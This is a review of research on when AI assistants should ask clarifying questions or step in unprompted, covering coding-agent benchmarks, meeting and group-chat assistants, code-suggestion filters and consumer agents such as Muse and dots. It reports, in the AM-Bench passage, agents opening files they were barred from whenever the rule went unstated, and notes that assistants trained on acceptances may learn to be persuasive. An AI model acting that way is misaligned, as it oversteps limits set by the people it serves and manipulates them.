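Training reduced overconfidence more than it improved accuracy. Dai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-9B on the shopping score. After training, the model ranked the right product first 24 per cent of the time, up from 15 per cent, and the share of conversations in which it was confident and wrong fell from 53 to 19 per cent. An assistant that has low confidence in its answer can at least ask again or hand over to someone else.

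### Coding agents and their clients

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks built from software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000 on the freelance site Upwork. The coding agent starts from an incomplete request and can question a simulated client, who knows all the requirements. When it has finished asking, it writes the software alone. A task counts as a success only if the software passes every test.

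GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, with 67 per cent. For two cheaper models, the researchers also varied when the agent could get information:

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Questions at any time | 26% | 13% |
| All requirements given at the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking helped a great deal, but the agents stopped too soon. Across the nine models, they ended the conversation with only 34 to 54 per cent of the hidden requirements fully disclosed, although they had no limit on the number of questions.

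The third row is odd because an agent that may ask at any time could still ask everything first, so the extra freedom can't hurt an agent that plans well. These agents evidently didn't plan well, and Li and colleagues suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with new answers as they went along. For now, making an agent ask before it starts is an easy way to improve its results.

*SWE-Clar* instructed agents to clarify important details, so its results measure how well they ask but give little evidence of whether they would have asked unprompted. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask unprompted in *AM-Bench*, using 20,160 runs. They took 48 computer tasks and either removed the goal, context or constraints or made them ambiguous. They ran five models in each of four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its input.

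How often agents asked questions depended more on the harness than on the model. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked in 27 per cent of runs in one harness, NullClaw, and in 9 to 11 per cent in the other three. A developer may therefore be able to change how often agents ask without changing the model.

Agents asked least often when their instructions left out a rule, such as a ban on opening certain files. They finished 77.5 per cent of these tasks and broke the rule every time. Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of asking. For each run in which an agent asked a question, they used that agent's success rate with full instructions. By this estimate, asking raised success from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 per cent when a rule was missing. Full instructions led to success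 about three quarters of the time, so agents must have asked in only about one in 20 of the runs with a missing rule.

An agent can easily tell when a request lacks a goal, because it can't start without one, but a request that lacks a rule still looks complete. To ask about the missing rule, the agent has to expect that people often leave out rules of this kind, and treat opening a private file as a reason to check.

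### How often agents ask in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while 13 per cent of stops were to clarify a vague request. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions).

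People with more experience supervised differently. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the most experienced in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent. (A turn is everything the agent does between two messages from the person.)

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3 per cent of turns, and people interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent. Baumann and colleagues were surprised to find far fewer questions than Anthropic had. Their developers were early adopters working in public, and the two studies may also have counted questions differently. Both studies relied on language models to classify what happened.

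Developers also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 per cent of prompts. Asking more questions would not have prevented all of these complaints, because some were about bugs. In other cases, people may not have known what they wanted until they saw the wrong thing.

Logs can't show whether an agent asks at the right times. They record its questions and the answers, but not what it would have done without asking or which questions it should have asked. Someone who finds the questions tiresome may also stop using the product. The increase in Claude Code's questions with task complexity has more than one explanation. Anthropic notes that features such as Plan Mode may affect when Claude Code asks, and that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

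The walking app's trial suggests a way around the problem. When an agent rates asking and going ahead about equally, the developer could have it choose between them at random, then compare how much of the work people keep in each case. This would measure the value of borderline questions with little risk to anyone.

### Do simulated people answer too well?

Most of the success rates above come from tests with simulated people, who are always available and never lose patience. If real people answer less readily and less clearly, the benefit of asking is smaller than it looks.

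Good evidence supports this objection. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real participants on a standard test of customer-service agents. The simulated people were too cooperative and too alike, rarely showed frustration, and made agents look more successful than they were with real people. More capable language models were not necessarily better at simulating people.

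*Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users overstated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks but understated it on hard ones. A developer therefore can't correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. The simulated users were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

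Dai and colleagues checked their simulator by having real people shop with three of the assistants. On average, the assistants found the right product 41 per cent of the time with real people and 42 per cent with simulated ones. GPT-5.4, however, scored higher with real people (1.15) than with simulated ones (0.98). The participants were describing things they had already bought, so the check doesn't cover people who are still making up their minds. GPT-5.4 committed quickly in the main test but took 10 to 12 turns in this check, so early commitment must depend partly on how people begin the conversation.

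The simulator's design can affect scores more than the choice of assistant does. Dai and colleagues used a simulated person whose wishes took shape gradually. GPT-5.4 scored about 1.0, almost the same as the largest Qwen model. When they removed the gradual change from the simulator, GPT-5.4's score rose to 1.22.

In *SWE-Clar*, a second language model checked each of the client's replies before the agent saw it. Based on Li and colleagues' figures, at least 7 per cent of the first drafts of these replies were wrong, and most of those errors never reached the agent. Nobody checks real clients' answers, so 49 per cent is probably optimistic for Luna.

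The comparison between asking and not asking is more reliable. Asking raised success from 6 to 49 per cent, and real people's answers would have to be far worse than the simulated ones to erase that gain. The evidence is weakest on how many questions to ask. Answering a fifth question doesn't inconvenience a simulated person, so the designer has to guess how much to penalise it, as with COACH's prompts.

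## From 2024: assistants that speak or act without being asked

The language-model assistants that decide when to ask the user a question all start from a request, however vague. A proactive assistant may speak or act when nobody has asked, so it also has to work out whether there is anything to help with. Lumière and LookOut faced this problem in the 1990s, but each could offer only a few kinds of help. An assistant built on a language model can find something relevant to say about almost any screen or conversation, so it has far more chances to help or interrupt.

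Tang and colleagues count an assistant as proactive only if it makes a choice that the person's instructions left open, and staying silent is one of the options. They exclude a timer, even though it speaks first, because the person has already decided when it will go off.

### Prompts, gates and explicit comparisons

The easiest way to build a proactive assistant is to prompt a language model at regular intervals with the latest messages or a screenshot and a question about whether to step in. This needs no training data, but the prompt doesn't require the model to account for the downside of interrupting the user.

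Other developers train a gate, a model that estimates how likely the person is to need help and triggers an offer when the estimate passes a cut-off. In 2024, Yaxi Lu and colleagues released ProactiveBench, a dataset for this purpose. According to Tang and colleagues, it has 6,790 synthetic events for training and 233 real ones for testing, and a second model predicts whether the person would accept the help.

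Even an accurate gate can cause many needless interruptions, because at most moments nobody needs help. Suppose an assistant checks every ten seconds, one check in 100 coincides with a real need, and the gate is right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not help is needed. In an hour, the assistant will interrupt usefully about three times and needlessly about 18 times. A gate that never allowed an interruption would be right 99 per cent of the time. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting false interruptions per hour alongside the usual measures of accuracy.

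The third way is to weigh the benefit of speaking against the disruption it would cause, as Horvitz did. ProMemAssist, a system for smart glasses, does this by estimating what the wearer is holding in working memory. Twelve people tried it in sessions of about an hour. It spoke more selectively than an assistant that used only a language model, and people engaged more with what it said.

Few recent assistants make this comparison in full. Tao An's *When Should the Agent Speak?*, a survey in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, describes two bodies of work that rarely cite each other. Research on interruptions from 1999 to 2017 modelled their downsides carefully, but the assistants it had to work with could do little. The proactive assistants of 2024 to 2026 are capable, but each accounts for only some of the downsides. One system penalises false alarms, another considers mental load,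 and others consider social awkwardness or computing time. According to the survey, no work combines these into a single penalty.

### What silence is worth

The formulation that Tang and colleagues published in September 2026 is a POMDP whose hidden state includes the person's goals, how urgently they need help and how interruptible they are. The assistant can stay silent, ask, assist or act, and it should step in only if the following difference is positive:

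Δ(b) = max over actions a other than silence of Q(b, a) − Q(b, silence)

Here b is the belief, and Q is the expected total reward from taking an option now and making the best choices afterwards. The value of staying silent therefore includes the chance to speak later.

For example, suppose some friends are planning a trip in a group chat, and the assistant knows a hotel's prices. While they are still discussing flights, mentioning the prices would be worth 4, less 1 for the interruption, or 3. If they move on to hotels, the same message will be worth 8, less 1, or 7. If the chance of this is 0.7, and the message is worth nothing otherwise, staying silent for now is worth 0.7 × 7 = 4.9. Δ is 3 − 4.9 = −1.9, so the assistant should wait, whereas under the one-step rule of the 1990s it would speak at once. Speaking now would be better only if the chance that hotels come up were below 3/7, or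 about 0.43.

Some actions should be off limits however large their expected benefit. In a planner that only subtracts penalties, a big enough benefit can outweigh the penalty for acting without permission. Tang and colleagues instead keep a record of what the person has agreed to and let the planner choose only actions that the record allows. Ordinary behaviour does not change this record, so accepting ten drafted emails does not give the assistant permission to send the eleventh. The assistant can still ask for permission, which can be worthwhile even when the goal is clear. The planner also rules out any action whose probability of severe harm is above a set limit.

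The person may also want a limit on interruptions. Suppose the assistant can send two alerts a day, and today's four possible alerts would be worth 5, 3, 2 and 1 after accounting for all other drawbacks. Subtracting 2.5 from each leaves only the first two worth sending. Economists call the amount subtracted a shadow price. It lets the assistant judge each alert as it comes up, without comparing it with the day's others, but someone has to estimate the right amount beforehand.

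Tang and colleagues offer this model as a way to describe and compare assistants, and do not assume that existing assistants solve it. To solve it, an assistant would need good estimates of what will happen if it waits. Prompted models rarely account for this, and most gates never learn it.

### Programmers with a proactive partner

Programming is convenient for testing proactive help because the assistant can see the code and researchers can check the result. Kevin Pu and colleagues built Codellaborator, an assistant that starts conversations based on what a programmer is doing in the editor. In their 2025 study, 18 programmers each used three versions: one that only answered prompts, one that also offered help unasked, and one that did both and showed where it was working and what it was doing.

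Programmers were more efficient with the proactive versions than with the one that waited for prompts, but the unrequested help disrupted their work. Showing the assistant's activity reduced the disruption. Proactive help could also leave people with less control over the code and a weaker understanding of it, which measuring speed would not reveal.

In 2024, Valerie Chen and colleagues reported a randomised study with 65 programmers. They too found that a proactive chat assistant made people more productive than one that waited for questions. A version that made suggestions much more often was less popular.

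Both studies show that unrequested help can be useful, but their sessions were too short to show whether people tire of it. In the HeartSteps trial, most of the effect of prompts to walk disappeared within six weeks. Tang and colleagues compared 13 recent datasets and studies of proactive assistants and found only two that measured outcomes for people. One was the hour-long test of ProMemAssist. The other followed a classroom assistant that 1,508 students used for a semester, but it had no comparison group and could not track individual students because the records were anonymous.

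### Raising a hand in a meeting

A spoken interruption takes up everybody's time, so a meeting is a harder test. Oh, Hiraki and colleagues (2026), in *Jarvis*, describe an assistant that joins a video meeting, follows the discussion and speaks when the group misses or misstates a fact in a document it has read. It combines prompts with fixed rules:

1. A language model labels each new remark. The labels include "missing fact", "incorrect fact" and "misattribution", which means wrongly claiming that something is in the document.
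2. A second prompt checks whether the participants have corrected the problem themselves. A fixed rule then confirms that the right value appeared in the last three turns.
3. The gate opens only when the model has flagged the same problem twice and nobody has resolved it.
4. The model writes a reply based on particular sentences in the document. If it can't cite any, Jarvis usually stays silent.

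Waiting for a second flag gives people time to correct themselves. This accounts only crudely for the value of waiting, because trivial and serious mistakes require the same number of flags.

The researchers first tested Jarvis on synthetic discussions of 180 research papers. It responded to 91 per cent of unanswered questions and 77 per cent of uncorrected errors. When participants corrected an error themselves, it stayed silent 97 per cent of the time. Without the gate and the check for corrections, it stayed silent 16 per cent of the time, and in 80 per cent of cases it spoke before anyone could correct the error.

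Next, 23 people discussed a paper with Jarvis in 14 live meetings. A researcher led each meeting and made deliberate mistakes from a prepared list. Jarvis decided to step in 164 times, and 85 per cent of these decisions came within two turns of the problem. All but one of the contributions were at least partly correct.

In the first part of each meeting, Jarvis waited for a pause and spoke. In the second part, it raised a virtual hand and waited for permission to speak. The average rating for not being intrusive rose from 3.57 to 4.70 out of 5, and the rating for not interrupting others rose from 3.83 to 4.57. But everyone experienced the speaking version first, so Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of raising a hand from the effect of the order, and people may have just got used to Jarvis.

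When asked directly, ten participants preferred the raised hand, five preferred speaking, and eight said it depended. If people had no preference, a split at least as uneven as ten to five would still occur about three times in ten, so the study is only weak evidence that people prefer the raised hand.

A raised hand is an unobtrusive way to ask to speak, because it lets someone who knows whether the speaker is about to finish choose the moment. But it takes longer than speaking without permission. Jarvis typically waited 6.5 seconds for permission, but one wait in ten was longer than 50 seconds. Nine times nobody responded within a minute, and Jarvis dropped the point. Such delays and dropped points may be fine for a minor correction, but not for a mistake in a figure that the group is about to act on.

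In the last two parts, the researchers had Jarvis speak after one flag and then after three. Participants' ratings did not clearly favor either setting. Overall, 14 of the 23 participants thought Jarvis spoke about the right amount, five thought it spoke too much, and four thought it spoke too little. However, these meetings had something for Jarvis to react to about every three minutes. An ordinary meeting would probably have less to correct, so a larger share of its interruptions might be unnecessary.

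### Speaking too early in a group chat

Jarvis was easy to score because a remark either contradicted the document or didn't. For most conversations, only the participants can say when they would have welcomed a piece of information. In *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked the participants. Their benchmark, PITCH, uses 35 typed conversations in which groups of two to four people discussed research or planned a trip or event.

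After each conversation, the participants wrote factual messages that could have helped them, such as the price of a bus ticket. Each person in the group then marked the ideal turn for each message and the earliest and latest acceptable turns, or said that it should not appear at all. In total, 89 participants made 1,091 judgements of 384 messages.

People agreed more on a range of acceptable turns for a message than on the ideal one. A typical acceptable window was six or seven turns long. At least one turn was acceptable to everyone in the group for 77 per cent of messages, but everyone chose the same ideal turn for only 30 per cent. Some messages fitted well in two places. For example, a suggestion about snacks fitted both when food first came up and when the group returned to it much later.

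Wang and colleagues then gave the messages to 15 language models in 28 configurations. In the most realistic test, a model received the conversation one turn at a time and had to decide at each turn whether to send the message, which it could send only once. The researchers also gave the same task to people who had not taken part in the conversations.

| | Chose a participant's ideal turn | Inside a participant's acceptable window |
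|---|---|---|
| Models, one turn at a time | 19.0% | 50.5% |
| Models, seeing five turns ahead | 22.4% | 52.2% |
| Models, seeing the whole conversation | 57.8% | 92.7% |
| Outsiders, one turn at a time | 23.7% | 53.7% |
| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% |

The models' usual mistake was to speak too soon. They sent 46 per cent of messages before the earliest time any participant found acceptable and only 1 per cent after the latest. On average, they sent a message 27 per cent of the way through the conversation, while participants placed it about halfway through.

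The outsiders were early 40 per cent of the time, so the models were only somewhat worse than people in the same position. The best configuration, which used Gemini 3.6 Flash, chose an ideal turn 33 per cent of the time, more often than the outsiders did. The participants had seen the whole conversation when they chose, so hindsight explains most of the large gap between them and the models.

The tendency to speak too early comes partly from having to decide again at every turn. Suppose the right moment is 25 turns away and the assistant has a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to speak at each turn. It will then speak too early 47 per cent of the time. An assistant in a real chat has the same problem, so its designer has to require much stronger evidence at each turn than a single decision would need.

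The test may also exaggerate the tendency, because each model had the finished message from the first turn, while a real assistant would often compose a message about the bus fare only after someone mentioned the bus.

The models' written reasoning suggests another cause. In the 13 models whose reasoning the researchers could inspect, 93 per cent of the justifications for speaking were based only on the message's relevance to the current turn. About one in 700 included a comparison with waiting for a better moment. A model that reasons this way would give the hotel prices while the friends were still discussing flights, because it leaves out the 4.9 points that silence is worth. But the researchers asked the models only whether to send the message now, and did not test whether asking them to compare this with waiting would have reduced the problem.

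### Good timing as a matter of degree

PITCH gives every turn in the acceptable window the same score, except the ideal one. But for someone assembling a machine, help may lose value with every second. *FLUID* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that changes continuously. It relies on 115 recorded sessions in which one person guided another through a task while watching through a head-mounted camera.

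For each piece of unrequested guidance, they marked the first sign that it might be necessary (t₁), the time when there was enough evidence to be sure (t₂) and the last moment when it was still useful (t₃). Speaking at time t scores

1 − 0.7 × [(t₂ − t) / (t₂ − t₁)]² between t₁ and t₂

√cos[90° × (t − t₂) / (t₃ − t₂)] between t₂ and t₃

and 0 at any other time. Suppose someone starts reaching for the wrong part at 0 seconds, the mistake is clear at 10, and a warning is no use after 30. A warning scores 0.3 at 0 seconds, 0.83 at 5, 1 at 10, 0.84 at 20 and 0.40 at 28. A short delay therefore hardly matters, but a long one does.

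To check the scoring, three researchers rated how appropriate each of 79 instructions would have been at six different times. A score that fell in a straight line on either side of the best moment had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with their ratings, compared with 0.65 for a score of 1 inside the window and 0 outside. The curved version matched the rating values even more closely. But Zhao and colleagues chose its two constants using the same ratings, and the people who received the guidance did not rate it.

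The recordings also show why an assistant can't speak every time a certain event happens. Only 13 per cent of completed steps called for guidance, such as an explanation of the next step, when people worked mostly on their own, compared with 66 per cent when they depended on an instructor. A rule to explain the next step after each completed one would suit people who depend on an instructor much better than those who work mostly on their own.

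The timing score covers only guidance the person needed, so it does not penalize an assistant for talking at other times. To account for that, Zhao and colleagues separately report the share of the assistant's remarks that were both appropriate and timely. A designer still has to decide how much of one score to give up for the other, and a penalty for interrupting would set that trade-off.

### Code suggestions and the trouble with acceptance

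Unrequested help has been tried most in code editors. These suggest the next few lines in grey while a programmer types, and the programmer can accept a suggestion with one key or keep typing. One unwanted suggestion does little harm, but programmers may see hundreds a day and have to read many of them.

In 2023 Hussein Mozannar and colleagues, including Horvitz, used records of 535 programmers working with GitHub Copilot to train a filter. It estimates the probability p that the programmer will accept a suggestion and hides the suggestion if p is too low. If an accepted suggestion saves S seconds of typing and reading any suggestion takes R seconds, showing it is worthwhile when

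p × S > R

With S at 10 and R at 3, the editor should show a suggestion if p is above 0.3. Part of the filter runs before the language model writes a suggestion, so it can also save the time spent generating ones the programmer would reject. When the researchers replayed the records, the filter could have hidden many of the rejected suggestions. But a replay can't show how programmers would have behaved with fewer suggestions.

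Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, built the decision into the model that writes the suggestions. In a September 2025 account of its method, it gave an example in which the model earns 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one, and earns nothing for staying silent. The expected reward of a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above one in four. This is Horvitz's threshold for acting, with a rejected suggestion counted as a third as bad as an accepted one is good.

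Cursor reported that the new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If people typed as much as before, they accepted about as many suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the missing suggestions were therefore ones they would have read and rejected. These figures are encouraging, but they do not measure whether programmers finished their work sooner.

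Without the penalty for rejection, the model would have had no reason to stay silent, as in a helper-action MDP, because the time people spend reading rejected suggestions wouldn't count. Using the acceptance rate as the reward leads to the opposite problem. The following figures are invented and use the same 10 and 3 seconds as above, for 100 pauses in typing:

| The editor makes a suggestion | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Net time saved |
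|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every pause | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0 s |
| When acceptance is fairly likely | 50 | 25 | 50% | 100 s |
| Only when acceptance is almost certain | 10 | 9 | 90% | 60 s |

The first policy gets the most acceptances and the third has the highest acceptance rate, but the second saves the most time. The third would save even less time if the safest suggestions were short ones, such as a closing bracket, which save hardly any typing. Mozannar and colleagues likewise warned that using acceptance as a reward can lead to poorer suggestions.

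Acceptance data also leave out the moments when the assistant stayed silent, so developers can see which suggestions people rejected but not when the assistant missed a chance to help. Tang and colleagues call this selective feedback. An assistant trained on acceptances will therefore favour the people and moments that already produce them. It may also learn to be persuasive, since people sometimes accept a suggestion only because that is the easiest option.

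A developer can estimate how a different policy would have done if the old assistant sometimes chose at random whether to speak and recorded the probability each time. Suppose it offered help with probability 0.2 at a certain kind of moment. To evaluate a new policy that always offers help at such moments, the developer counts the result of each recorded offer five times. This method can't be used to evaluate help that the old assistant never offered. It also becomes unreliable over long sequences, because these weights multiply. A run of three such offers would count 125 times, so the estimate could depend on a few unusual cases.

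Researchers must still decide what counts as a good result. Tao An points out that they have no shared, validated measure for everyday assistance, so reinforcement learning would have no trustworthy reward to maximize.

### Dots and Muse

In autumn 2026 two large companies released proactive assistants for the general public. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an assistant that runs on its own computer in the cloud, continues to work on a person's goals after they close the app, and makes suggestions unprompted. For example, it can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* followed on 29 September and announced always-on assistants called dots. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, monitor ongoing work, and suggest or complete the next steps.

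On 2 December, OpenAI extended dots to subscribers of the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples of what a dot might do unasked. It might notice that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal. It might also notice that a television someone bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the person approves.

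The companies are clearest about when their assistants need permission. Muse checks with the person before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and a separate program on the same machine has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Dots also ask for approval before sensitive actions. This resembles the record of permissions that Tang and colleagues recommend, because whether the assistant asks depends on the kind of action and not only on its confidence.

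Meta and OpenAI have disclosed less about how their assistants time suggestions. Meta explains that Muse comes back when something changes or when it needs approval, but not how it decides whether a change justifies an interruption. OpenAI's examples show what might prompt a dot to speak, but not how much a bill has to rise before it does, or whether it would wait for a meeting to end. These descriptions don't show whether either assistant uses a prompt, a trained gate or an explicit comparison of a suggestion's benefit with the disruption it causes.

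Working in the background does make some interruptions more worthwhile. By the time the dot mentions the television, it has already checked the policy, and the person only has to approve the request. If an interruption costs the person $1, an alert about a possible $300 refund is worth sending whenever the chance of getting the money is above one in 300. But almost any tip about money would pass that test, and an assistant that reads someone's email, bills and shopping accounts could find dozens a day. It therefore also needs a limit on the number of alerts, or a cost per interruption that rises with each one.

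Meta lists controls over which apps Muse can use, what it remembers and whether it can send email, but does not mention a control over how often Muse makes suggestions. The Lumière prototype let users adjust this with a slider.
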